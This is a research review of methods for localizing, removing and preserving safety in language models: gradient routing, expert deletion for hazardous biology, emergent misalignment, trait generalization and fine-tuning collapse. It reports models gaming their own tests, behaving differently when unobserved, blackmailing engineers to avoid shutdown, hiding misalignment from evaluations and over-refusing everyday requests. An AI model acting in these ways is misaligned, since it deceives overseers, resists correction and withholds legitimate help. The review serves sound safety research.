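Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on English and Spanish stories, then measured how much Spanish leaked into the part of the network that remained after the Spanish part was removed. When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the remaining network learned as much from those 144 million tokens as an ordinary model would from about 965,000, or 0.7 per cent as many. The leak was smaller in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million weights. Masking removed more Spanish than filtering unless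 the labels caught every Spanish text. Over most of the range of labelling errors they tried, the masked model was also somewhat worse at English than the filtered one.

The evidence for the mechanism is less direct. Shilov and colleagues found that, in a model trained with complete labels, Spanish text produced relatively larger gradients in the removable weights than in the others. But the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages. The researchers suggest that the direction of these updates may matter more than their size.

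Absorption should fail if the removable part is switched off while the network trains on unlabelled texts, because that part then cannot help reduce the network's errors on them. Cloud and colleagues saw this with DEMix, an older design in which only one module per layer runs at a time. When any labels were missing, deleting the module meant to hold the stories to be forgotten did not make the model worse at those stories.

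It should also fail if the unlabelled texts need features that the module didn't learn from the labelled ones. Related material can be surprisingly broad. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one number inside a network, "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same number. But a module that has learned about viruses may not help much with an unusual text about toxins. Shilov and colleagues removed labels from Spanish texts at random, and Roland and colleagues also removed their labels at random, but a real classifier is most likely to miss the unusual texts.

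### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Most developers already have a trained model, with its knowledge spread through the weights. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026), Jin, Ma and colleagues tried to move hazardous knowledge into new parts of such models. They used mixture-of-experts models, whose experts are easy to add and delete. The version of Qwen3.5 they used, for example, has 35 billion weights and 256 experts in each layer, eight of which process each token.

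Jin and colleagues added eight experts to every layer, copied from the existing experts that were used more for hazardous texts than for general ones, and weakened the originals. Of the experts, training on hazardous texts then updated only the new ones. Training on general texts left out the new experts and updated only the old ones, which were no longer trained on hazardous material and were supposed to forget it. Extra penalties trained the model to send hazardous tokens to the new experts. After deleting those experts, they applied a light round of RMU to remove remaining hazardous knowledge.

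The table shows scores on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology where guessing would score 25 per cent. The fine-tuning used general instructions without the life-science material.

| Model version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| New experts deleted, then clean-up | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
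| Cleaned, fine-tuned with new experts attached, then deleted | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| Cleaned, fine-tuned without the new experts | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |

The new experts held the knowledge. Putting them back into the cleaned Qwen model raised its score from 32.4 to 80.8, and in Intern-S2, deleting the same number of randomly chosen old experts hardly changed the score. But the rest of the network also held much of it, since deleting the new experts with no other change left scores between 63 and 70.

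Jin and colleagues emphasise the fourth row, in which the developer fine-tunes the model with the new experts attached and deletes them before release. Most of what the model relearned about biology seems to have been stored in the new experts and deleted with them, although Intern-S2's score still rebounded to 55.0. The last row is closer to the situation of a company that downloads the public model, which lacks the deleted experts. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 without those experts returned their scores almost exactly to their levels before the clean-up. This suggests that deletion had permanently removed about a third of the above-chance performance, and that the clean-up had mostly hidden the rest.

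Even deletion was better than the clean-up alone. Cleaning up the original Qwen model without moving anything lowered its score to 41.6, but the same fine-tuning brought it back to 78.8.

The method also removed some harmless knowledge. Qwen's MMLU score fell from 82.4 to 77.2 after the deletion and clean-up. Biology and health subjects made up 15 per cent of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the loss across the three models. Removing cybersecurity from Gemma reduced its score on school mathematics from 71.4 to 53.6, though fine-tuning recovered most of the loss. Cloud and colleagues had warned that no routing method can avoid such losses completely when a harmful capability depends on the same knowledge as a useful one.

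### From subjects to dispositions

A model that has lost its knowledge of virology can still lie or help with a burglary. Honesty and judgement about harm are dispositions that apply across subjects. An honest model has to be honest about virology, taxes and its own mistakes, so whatever makes it honest has to draw on everything it knows. That mechanism could still be small, as a volume control is small although it affects every sound. But confining virology knowledge to one part of a network does not show that such a small mechanism exists or that training can put it in a chosen place.

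Deleting a module is also useful only if it holds something the developer wants to remove. If honesty sat in a removable module, anyone with the weights could remove it. The developer would instead have to concentrate the bad disposition in the removable part, so that a good one remains after deletion.

Cloud and colleagues tried this with a simple agent on a grid of 25 squares. The developer wanted the agent to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost, but could only sometimes see which one it had reached, and the agent could tell when it was being observed. Trained with ordinary rewards, the agent learned to avoid ghosts when observed and to seek nearby ghosts when not. With gradient routing, observed visits to diamonds updated one module and observed visits to ghosts updated another. The diamond module alone then outperformed the agents the researchers trained by other methods, even when the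 developer could observe only 1 per cent of squares.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developer did not intend. The researchers gave an 8-billion-weight Qwen model number puzzles and asked for both a solution and a test of that solution. The model earned the reward if its solution passed its own test, so it could cheat by weakening the test. An automatic monitor caught only one form of cheating, replacing the test with one that always passes. When the researchers penalised flagged attempts, the model stopped doing that and instead removed one of the test's rules in about 26 per cent of attempts.

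Ward and colleagues then froze the model and added two sets of neurons, one to keep and one to delete. Flagged attempts updated only the removable set, and other attempts updated both. They also trained the permanent set on separate programming problems that gave no opportunity to cheat. With both sets active, the model cheated in up to 38 per cent of attempts. Deleting the removable set reduced cheating almost to zero, and the model still solved puzzles honestly about 16 percentage points more often than before training. When every attempt updated both sets, the model still cheated in about 22 per cent of attempts after the removable set was deleted.

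This is good evidence that training can isolate a newly learned habit, but weaker evidence about a general tendency to cheat. The model never took up the undetected forms of cheating, perhaps because the detected form already earned full reward, so the deletion had no such habits to remove. Six toy tasks with a much smaller model better tested whether deletion also removes undetected cheating. In one, the model earned extra reward for adding words such as "actually", which the monitor flagged, or "indeed", which it did not. Across the six tasks, deletion greatly reduced both detected and undetected cheating. But it often left the model worse at the intended task than a penalty did, possibly because some of the useful skill went into the removable set. Ward and colleagues also did not find the strong difference in gradient sizes that Shilov and colleagues had reported, so they consider their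 own evidence for absorption weak.

The largest experiment by Ward and colleagues trained a 32-billion-weight model on records of programming work, half of which contained cheating. After the deletion, the model was told to cheat on 99 tasks and never did. The untrained model cheated on about 30 per cent, as did a model trained only on honest work. The original weights were frozen, so any difference from the untrained model must come from the trained set that remained. That set may have learned to counteract cheating while the removable set was making it more likely, in which case the two sets were not independent. Ward and colleagues trained only one model per method in this experiment, and they note that ignoring a user's instruction is not always desirable.

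A broader disposition has been harder to confine to particular weights. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the source of this effect in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. He gave the model identical answers, preceded by a description of the speaker as either reckless or careful, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The main differences pointed in similar directions across four unrelated subjects, with an average overlap of 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions.

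Blocking these directions in the model's activity throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Blocking random directions had no effect, and neither did blocking weight updates along the original directions. Three attempts to edit the disposition out of the weights after training also failed. The weight-based methods probably failed because many different changes to the weights can produce the same change in activity. Blocking the directions in activity also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the fine-tuning data, so it did not separate that behaviour from the misalignment. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports a similar success from penalising chosen internal features, but the misalignment returned with longer training.

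A learned refusal policy can be easier to separate from knowledge. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports removing a direction linked to political censorship from the activity of four models. Three then answered the political questions accurately, so their refusal policy had been separate from the facts it concealed. This separation also made the refusal easy to remove. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, made up false answers 72 per cent of the time, which suggests that its policy and knowledge were entangled.

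## The case that coupling can help safety

Other researchers hope to use coupling to improve safety. If good traits are coupled, a developer who trains a few of them may get others without training them directly, which would help in situations that nobody thought to test. This hope mostly concerns coupling among safety traits, such as honesty and unwillingness to cheat. Coupling between safety and skill is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

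### Belyaev's foxes

In 1959 the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness. His team bred from roughly the tamest 10 per cent of each generation, according to *Human Social Evolution*. After several generations, most of the foxes approached people instead of fearing or attacking them. They also had floppy ears, curly tails, shorter legs and snouts, and new coat patterns, and they mated outside the usual season, though nobody had selected for these traits. *Being a Dog* adds that the tame foxes had much less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood. The experiment became a famous example of a correlated response.

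However, the foxes were not wild to begin with. By 1959, the population had lived in captivity for about 50 years. Some of their ancestors came from Prince Edward Island in Canada. *Fear and Foxes* explains that breeders there valued foxes with beautiful fur that could reproduce in captivity. Lord and colleagues argued in 2019 that several of the reported changes began before the experiment.

*Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* supports them with evidence from skulls. It compares wild foxes, farmed foxes not bred for tameness, and farmed foxes bred for tameness. All three groups differed in skull shape, but the wild foxes differed more from either farmed group than the farmed groups did from each other. The samples were small, and skulls provide no evidence about ears or tails. Still, some of the apparent effect of selection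 for tameness probably came from fur farming, so the fair comparison is between tame foxes and unselected farmed ones.

The wider pattern is also uncertain. Most domesticated mammals show only some of the traits that supposedly go with tameness, according to *The taming of the neural crest*. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* attributes the shared traits to a different cause.

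### Bad behaviour that spreads

In language models, the first strong evidence of such broad coupling came from bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, and later in *Nature*, that fine-tuning on code with security flaws can cause emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings. The models gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on matters unrelated to programming. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code requested for a harmless educational reason. Flawed code therefore caused misalignment only when the model was giving it to someone who had not asked for it.

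In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in other subjects. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and then answer them correctly, with obvious errors, or with subtle errors. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

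The effect can be large. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. The effect also depends on the share of bad examples in the training data. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but for code the share had to reach three-quarters.

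As with the foxes, some of the change may have another cause. Fine-tuning on almost anything can erode earlier safety training, as Cao and colleagues saw with Alpaca. Wang and colleagues tested for this by repeating their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so erosion cannot explain most of their result.

But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that even good data can cause some broad misalignment. They trained models on chemistry questions from a public website, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each. Both sets caused some broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. Comparing the two trained models therefore isolates the effect of bad answers better than comparing either with the original model.

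### From a bad habit to a bad character

Wang and colleagues propose that the spread begins in pretraining. A model that learns to predict text by many kinds of people, including villains and cynics, has to represent what they tend to write. These representations, or personas, remain available after the model becomes an assistant. Fine-tuning on wrong car advice then rewards any internal change that makes the wrong answers more likely, and strengthening a persona that gives bad advice is one such change. That persona also affects answers about money and health, so those get worse too.

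A small calculation shows why training might favour the broad change. Suppose a network's tendency to give bad car advice is 3p + q, where p strengthens a reckless persona on every subject and q affects only cars. A gradient step moves p three times as far as q, and each unit of p has three times the effect, so p produces nine-tenths of the change. If the tendency to give bad cooking advice is 3p + r, the same step raises it by 90 per cent as much. Changing q alone would be a narrow solution that produces the same car advice, but q would have to move three times as far as p would if p changed alone.

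To look for real personas, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on wrong answers. They then strengthened each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best. One, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

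Reddy and colleagues found signs of the coupling in gradients. They measured how closely each code example's gradient matched the gradients of harmful answers on other subjects. In a Mistral model, a random insecure example matched more closely than a random secure one 86.5 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. In a Qwen model the figure was only 60.4 per cent. Both models were already misaligned, so the figures are weaker evidence about the coupling at the start of training.

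Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the broad solution with a narrow one. They argue, in Reddy and colleagues' summary, that the broad solution is more stable, reaches a lower training loss and has more influence on how the model predicts ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues looked for a better alternative by training a Qwen model on risky financial advice with different step-size schedules. No schedule produced a clearly safer model that had learned the advice equally well. On the larger sets of test questions, the best differences were only about 2 to 5 points out of 100.

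That search covered one model and one dataset, and other methods can find narrow solutions. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified weights that contributed to emergent misalignment, then set them to zero in a fresh copy of the model before fine-tuning it. The copy still learned to give bad medical, financial or sports advice, but showed much less misalignment on other subjects.

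### How general is the bad character?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that fine-tuning switches on a general evil persona. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the centre of the fine-tuning data, then had another model grade how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and data, prompts closer to the training data drew more evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. When models were instead instructed to act evil, the average correlation across four models was close to zero (−0.08), but individual correlations ranged from −0.66 to 0.69.

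They also changed the format of the training data but kept its content, such as by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code. This cut the rate of broad misalignment by about half on average. In an Olmo model, the internal directions associated with bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, while those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent.

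Some of this fits the persona account if a persona is stronger in contexts that resemble its training. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that one direction represents bad character in general. Wang and colleagues had already seen similar differences: their code models more often expressed a desire for control, and their advice models more often gave harmful recommendations. Orgad and colleagues found that weights identified from one subject usually reduced misalignment after training on another, but all three of their subjects took the form of advice. Coupling may be strong within such a family and weak outside it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still describes the reason for the broad spread as contested.

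### Good behaviour that spreads

If bad habits can spread through a shared persona, good ones might too. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, then trained it on correct data for 35 steps of four examples each. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent with secure code and to 0.5 per cent with correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code. The model trained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so the health advice reduced the broader misalignment more thoroughly than the original coding habit.

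This is good evidence of coupling, but it shows recovery rather than improvement on an ordinary assistant. The recovery may also be less complete than it looks. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which some interventions hid emergent misalignment, so a model passed the usual tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues.

In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a Mistral-7B model that had learned to be helpful but not safe. More than 90 per cent of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe. They fine-tuned it on 500 helpful examples and 500 safe answers about either harassment or illegal acts. Even the least successful of the resulting models gave unsafe answers 56 percentage points less often across a broad set of harms, and the models also improved on kinds of harm that the researchers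 had removed from the training data. Training on a wide range of harms worked better still.

Many of the safe answers were refusals, so the model may have learned to decline anything that sounds bad. To test whether models learn something more specific, Del Pinal and colleagues based the safe answers on four statements of values. Models trained on consequentialist answers, which judge acts by their results, became more likely to endorse consequentialist beliefs, while models trained on answers based on duty became less likely to endorse them. A habit of refusing would not explain that difference.

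The most extensive test comes from OpenAI. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, listed 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and generated difficult conversations about them in 12 subject areas. They replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the traits. They trained a second model on only the usual data, with the same amount of computation. The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of 53 other safety and benefit tests, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 points higher. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

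They then trained another model with added conversations that were all about health. It improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. The table gives some of its scores out of 100, together with the capability scores of the model trained on all 12 subjects.

| Test | Subjects of the added conversations | Usual training | With added conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | Health | 13.6 | 40.0 |
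| Not deceiving in written reasoning | Health | 59.5 | 66.3 |
| Questions about alignment | Health | 94.0 | 98.3 |
| Graduate-level science | All 12 | 71.5 | 76.2 |
| Competition mathematics | All 12 | 66.2 | 71.0 |
| Software engineering | All 12 | 23.4 | 30.5 |
| Following instructions | All 12 | 16.4 | 17.6 |

Conversations about medication don't teach a model about cheating on code, so the result in the first row is hard to explain without some shared tendency. The rewards mattered more than the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the 12-subject conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of the ten safety and health tests they checked improved significantly.

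The model trained on all 12 subjects also resisted bad instructions better. When it was prompted to give poor medical guidance, its average score on five health tests fell from 45.5 to about 33.6, while the ordinary model's fell from 39.5 to 14.4. Prompting for careful guidance helped both models about equally, so the training had not simply made the model less responsive to prompts.

### Reasons, values and earlier training

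Developers can also try to train an assistant's character by explaining why it should behave well. Anthropic had found that models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how to prevent this. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a short web summary, training on good responses cut the blackmail rate from 22 to 15 per cent, and to 3 per cent when the same responses included ethical deliberation. Three million tokens of advice to users with ethical dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of data that imitated the test scenarios. The user faced the dilemma in the advice data, so the improvement had to carry over from advising others to the model's own conduct.

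Training before fine-tuning affects how a model generalizes from fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a specification, which states how the model should behave. They did this after pretraining but before alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents described.

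Developers can start even earlier, during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* describes models with 6.9 billion weights pretrained on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Extra documents about well-behaved AI lowered the misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent, with the marginal effect on general capabilities mentioned earlier. Extra documents about misaligned AI made behaviour worse. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them. This fits Wang and colleagues' account, in which pretraining supplies the personas that later training strengthens.

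### Coupling among safety traits, and between safety and skill

A developer wants safety traits to be strongly coupled to one another but not harmfully coupled to skill. Suppose the gradients for honesty, fairness and mathematics all have length 1, and the honesty gradient has a cosine of 0.6 with the fairness gradient and zero with the mathematics gradient. A small training step along the honesty gradient then raises fairness by 60 per cent as much as honesty and leaves mathematics unchanged. Young's tax rate measures only the coupling between safety and capability, so it would be zero here if mathematics were the only capability to protect.

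Orgad and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. They scored each weight by how much it helped a jailbroken model produce harmful answers, discarded those that also mattered for ordinary instructions, and set the highest-scoring of the rest to zero. In an 8-billion-weight Llama, they changed only about 40,000 to 80,000 weights. Zeroing the weights identified from requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The sets for different harms overlapped substantially with one another but hardly at all with a set for factual trivia.

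The low overlap with trivia is partly a result of the method, which discards weights that matter for ordinary tasks before making the comparison. Removing the weights gave better evidence. Most skills survived, although the models became worse at following instructions and refused more harmless requests. The separation was also clearer in alignment-trained models than in their pretrained versions, so developers may already be producing some of the coupling pattern they want.

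However, safety traits do not all belong to one group. Removing the weights for producing harmful content left the models largely able to recognise harmful requests, explain the danger and refuse, and removing refusal left their ability to produce harmful content intact. Training one of these abilities may therefore do little for the others. Honesty does seem to overlap with good conduct more generally. *Activation Steering* reports that shifting a misaligned Llama model's internal activity towards honesty reduced its share of misaligned answers from 40.7 per cent to between 20.8 and 24.2 per cent.

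Jagadeesh and colleagues also looked for a common factor in the scores of OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many alignment tests. The average correlation between tests was only 0.11, though a single composite accounted for 28 per cent of the variance, more than chance would produce. These correlations are across different models, and newer models may do better on several tests because the company worked on each problem separately. The health experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers changed one thing and measured the rest.

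Evidence that safety and skill help each other is weaker. Jagadeesh and colleagues' capability scores all rose, which would support the idea if good character caused the gains. But the gains in mathematics and instruction-following could have been due to chance, and the published error bars reflect variation between samples, not between repeated training runs. The safest interpretation is that the extra training did not measurably reduce skill. Greater skill also does not reliably make a model safer. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, training a model to reason raised both its accuracy and its rate of harmful answers.

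### Aiming the spread

Coupling can also spread unwanted traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues' 12-subject model refused 2.7 per cent of everyday requests, compared with 1.5 per cent for the ordinary model. On the safety tests, its refusal rate rose from 13.2 to 23.9 per cent. A developer who rewards caution about medicine may get caution about other things too, whether or not it is useful there. Refusals do not explain most of the improvement, since scores rose on 19 of 20 tests even when neither model refused. But the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points, on the 16 tests that used real user data.

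It is hard to predict which good examples will generalize best. In Del Pinal and colleagues' experiment, answers based on virtue produced the safest model when the training covered many harms, but consequentialist answers did better on the same general test when the training covered only harassment. A company that chose its model's values from the first comparison could find the model less safe than expected in unfamiliar situations.

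Good traits may also spread less readily than bad ones. Imitating a few thousand wrong answers was enough to spread misalignment, whereas the OpenAI model needed difficult conversations, each with its own criteria for a good answer. In the car-advice calculation, good examples lower p as efficiently as bad ones raise it, but an assistant that already gives good advice makes few errors to correct, so p hardly moves. That may be why Wang and colleagues saw no obvious effect from correct advice until they trained a misaligned model on it. The ordinary OpenAI model scored 40.6 out of 100 on the trained traits, so it still had plenty to learn. A fair comparison would start with a model halfway between good and bad and train it equally in each direction, which none of these experiments did.

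Measuring gradients could help developers choose more precisely which training data to remove. Reddy and colleagues used gradients to filter Tulu 3, an open collection of about 939,000 training examples, removing the 20 per cent whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers. Training on the rest reduced the success rate of an automated jailbreak by up to 22 per cent and largely preserved or improved capability. The removed examples included arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to use software tools, which someone looking for harmful text would probably have kept.

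## Whether a separation lasts through further training

Gradient-based data filtering and many methods of freezing weights or projecting updates rely on gradients, which change as training changes the weights. An update that doesn't affect safety at the first step may therefore damage it at the hundredth. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that this is why harmless fine-tuning so often weakens refusal, and that under certain conditions the damage is "structurally inevitable".

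### Which directions are sensitive

Springer and colleagues measure safety by the average log probability that a model gives to good answers, such as refusals of harmful requests. The log probability of each answer has a slope with respect to every weight. The Fisher information matrix, F, is a table with a row and a column for each weight, and each entry is the average product of two weights' slopes. They assume that the starting model already gives good answers exactly the right probabilities, so no small change can improve on it. A small change Δθ in the weights then causes

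safety loss ≈ ½ΔθᵀFΔθ

which is half the average squared change in log probability. The eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which a small movement changes the answers most. If one direction has an eigenvalue of 100 and another has 0.01, moving 0.1 along the first costs 0.5, and moving 0.1 along the second costs 0.00005.

Springer and colleagues' Alignment Instability Condition has three parts. First, nearly all the sensitivity lies in a few directions, which span the sensitive subspace. Second, the new task's first gradient is almost at right angles to that subspace. Third, the gradient turns towards the subspace as training changes the weights, and the curvature coupling, γ, measures how strongly it turns.

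### How a path bends

A network with two weights shows how further training can undo a separation. Suppose its skill at a new task is M = w₁ + w₁w₂, both weights start at zero, and moving w₂ away from zero weakens refusal, with a safety loss of ½w₂². The gradient of M is (1 + w₂, w₁), which is (1, 0) at the start, at right angles to the sensitive direction. With a step size of 0.1, the first step raises w₁ to 0.1 and leaves w₂ at zero. Now that w₁ is positive, raising w₂ also improves skill. The gradient is (1, 0.1), so the second step raises w₂ to 0.01, and after five steps w₂ has reached 0.10.

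Let t be the step size multiplied by the number of steps. At first, w₁ is roughly t. The speed of w₂ equals w₁, so w₂ moves a distance of about t²/2. The safety loss is half the square of that distance, or about t⁴/8.

The same steps work for a real network. If g is the gradient of the task loss at the start and H is the table of how each slope changes with each weight, then

change in weights ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg

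When g has no component in the sensitive subspace, the first term causes no drift there. If Hg has a component there, the second term causes drift that grows as t². The safety loss depends on the square of the drift, so it grows as t⁴.

A task that overlaps directly with the sensitive subspace causes drift proportional to t, and therefore a loss proportional to t². The table compares the network above with one in which w₂ rises by 0.1t from the start.

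| Training time, t | Loss from direct overlap | Loss from curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.0000125 |
| 0.2 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.4 | 0.0008 | 0.0032 |

Doubling the training time multiplies the loss from direct overlap by 4 and the loss from curvature by 16, though curvature does less damage at first. Springer and colleagues offer this fourth-power growth as an explanation for sudden safety failures, and it does explain small early losses followed by a steep rise. It fits less well with one of the cases they cite, in which refusals dropped sharply within five training steps. Direct overlap is a simpler explanation for that case.

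### What the proof leaves open

The theorem gives a lower limit on drift into the sensitive subspace, weighted by F. This limit is roughly γt²/2 − εt, minus an error that grows as t³, where ε is the small overlap that the condition allows at the start. The limit is negative until t exceeds 2ε/γ, so it doesn't guarantee any drift before then, and the error can outweigh it if t is large. If γ is zero, the theorem doesn't guarantee drift at any t. The claim that drift is inevitable therefore holds at most for tasks and models that meet the condition, and nobody has shown how common they are.

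The step from drift to loss also has a gap. The proof subtracts an error of order t³ from a loss of order t⁴, but when t is small the error is larger than the loss. The fourth power can still be right, because a t³ term would change sign if the path were run backwards, so a loss that is never negative cannot begin with one. But the size of the t⁴ term also depends on whether the safe region is curved.

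Suppose refusal in the two-weight network depends on w₂ − ½w₁² instead of w₂, so the safety loss is ½(w₂ − ½w₁²)². At the start, the Fisher matrix and the task gradient are the same as before, so all three parts of the condition hold. But the safe region is now a curved valley that the training path follows closely, so the safety loss grows only as t⁸. Springer and colleagues partly cover such cases in an appendix, where the fourth-power result requires γ to be larger than a term for how fast the sensitive subspace turns. Curvature can damage safety, as the first version of the network shows, but the condition as stated does not guarantee that it will.

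### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues tested two parts of this account on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. To check that sensitivity lies in a few directions, they calculated gradients for 100 safe answers, compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers per weight matrix, and found that the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix fell sharply. Some of that fall was inevitable, because 100 gradients can produce at most 100 eigenvalues above zero. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) made a better comparison in *SafeAnchor*, using the LoRA weights of a Llama-2 model. About eight directions per layer accounted for 90 per cent of the eigenvalue total for safety data, while a random sample of training data gave an almost flat spectrum.

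The other test used an overlap score, ΔθᵀFΔθ, where Δθ is the model's total weight change. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and graded their answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The risky financial advice and bad medical advice datasets came from research on emergent misalignment. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Training data | Harmfulness after full fine-tuning | Harmfulness after LoRA |
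|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Random Alpaca examples | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca examples chosen to weaken safety | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.51 | 4.89 |

After full fine-tuning, the score was higher for the harmful datasets than for the harmless ones, but it did not clearly distinguish the selected Alpaca examples. With LoRA, the score did not clearly predict harm. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA adds new dominant directions, which would make a Fisher matrix from the original model less useful. They say the results show that all fine-tuning increases harmfulness, but harmfulness did not increase in two of the LoRA runs on Llama.

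Curvature and direct overlap both end with a weight change in the sensitive subspace, so the score cannot distinguish them. Testing the theory requires measuring the first gradient, the curvature term and the growth of the loss over time. Springer and colleagues considered the curvature term too computationally demanding to calculate, and they did not report how the loss grew. They proved a result about drift and tested whether total overlap correlates with harm, but they did not test the mechanism that connects the two.

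Other work supports the Fisher formula without testing the curvature. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) derives a similar result, in which refusal depends on the sharpest directions and on how much of an update lies along them. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Batra, Karuturi and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 30 tasks and report that their Fisher-based predictions accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in lost alignment. Their law for a sequence of tasks is quadratic, as expected from direct overlap.

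### A block that applies at every step

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) presents GuardSpace, a method that directly challenges the claim that projection offers only temporary protection. GuardSpace reverses the null-space safety training of Niu and colleagues by protecting the model's response to harmful prompts while the model learns a useful task.

Zhang and colleagues give the original model several hundred harmful prompts and, for each weight matrix, collect the inputs it receives in a table, X. They build a projector P for which PX = 0 and train a LoRA addition of the form BAP. The addition has no effect on those inputs, because BAPX = 0 for any B and A. They also initialize B and A from the parts of the original weights that contribute least to the response to harmful prompts, and freeze the rest.

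Springer and colleagues cite GuardSpace as a defence that works only at first, but their theorem concerns unrestricted training. In the network where M = w₁ + w₁w₂, projecting the w₂ component out of every step keeps w₂ at zero for as long as training lasts, even though the gradient turns towards w₂. Checking only that the first gradient is harmless does not provide this protection.

As with the method of Niu and colleagues, the guarantee for the sampled prompts does not depend on small steps, so it holds even if the safe region is curved. Like that method, it does not cover other harmful prompts and needs directions that the sampled inputs never use.

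To test the method, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics mixed with 10 per cent unsafe examples.

| Version | Harmful answers (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4.4 | 13.0 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 56.0 | 23.8 |
| Special starting point, no projector | 52.0 | 28.6 |
| Projector, ordinary starting point | 5.2 | 26.2 |
| Both (GuardSpace) | 3.6 | 28.0 |

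The projector provided nearly all the protection. When the share of unsafe examples rose to 20 per cent, 60.0 per cent of answers were harmful with ordinary LoRA and 2.4 per cent with GuardSpace. The rate was 24.8 per cent with a projector built from 120 prompts and about 5 per cent with one built from 220 or more. In a longer run with the projector, the attack rate stayed close to its minimum through all eight passes over the data, but without the projector it rose above 20 per cent after six or seven. The projector stayed fixed throughout, so such a restriction can last longer than Springer and colleagues suggest.

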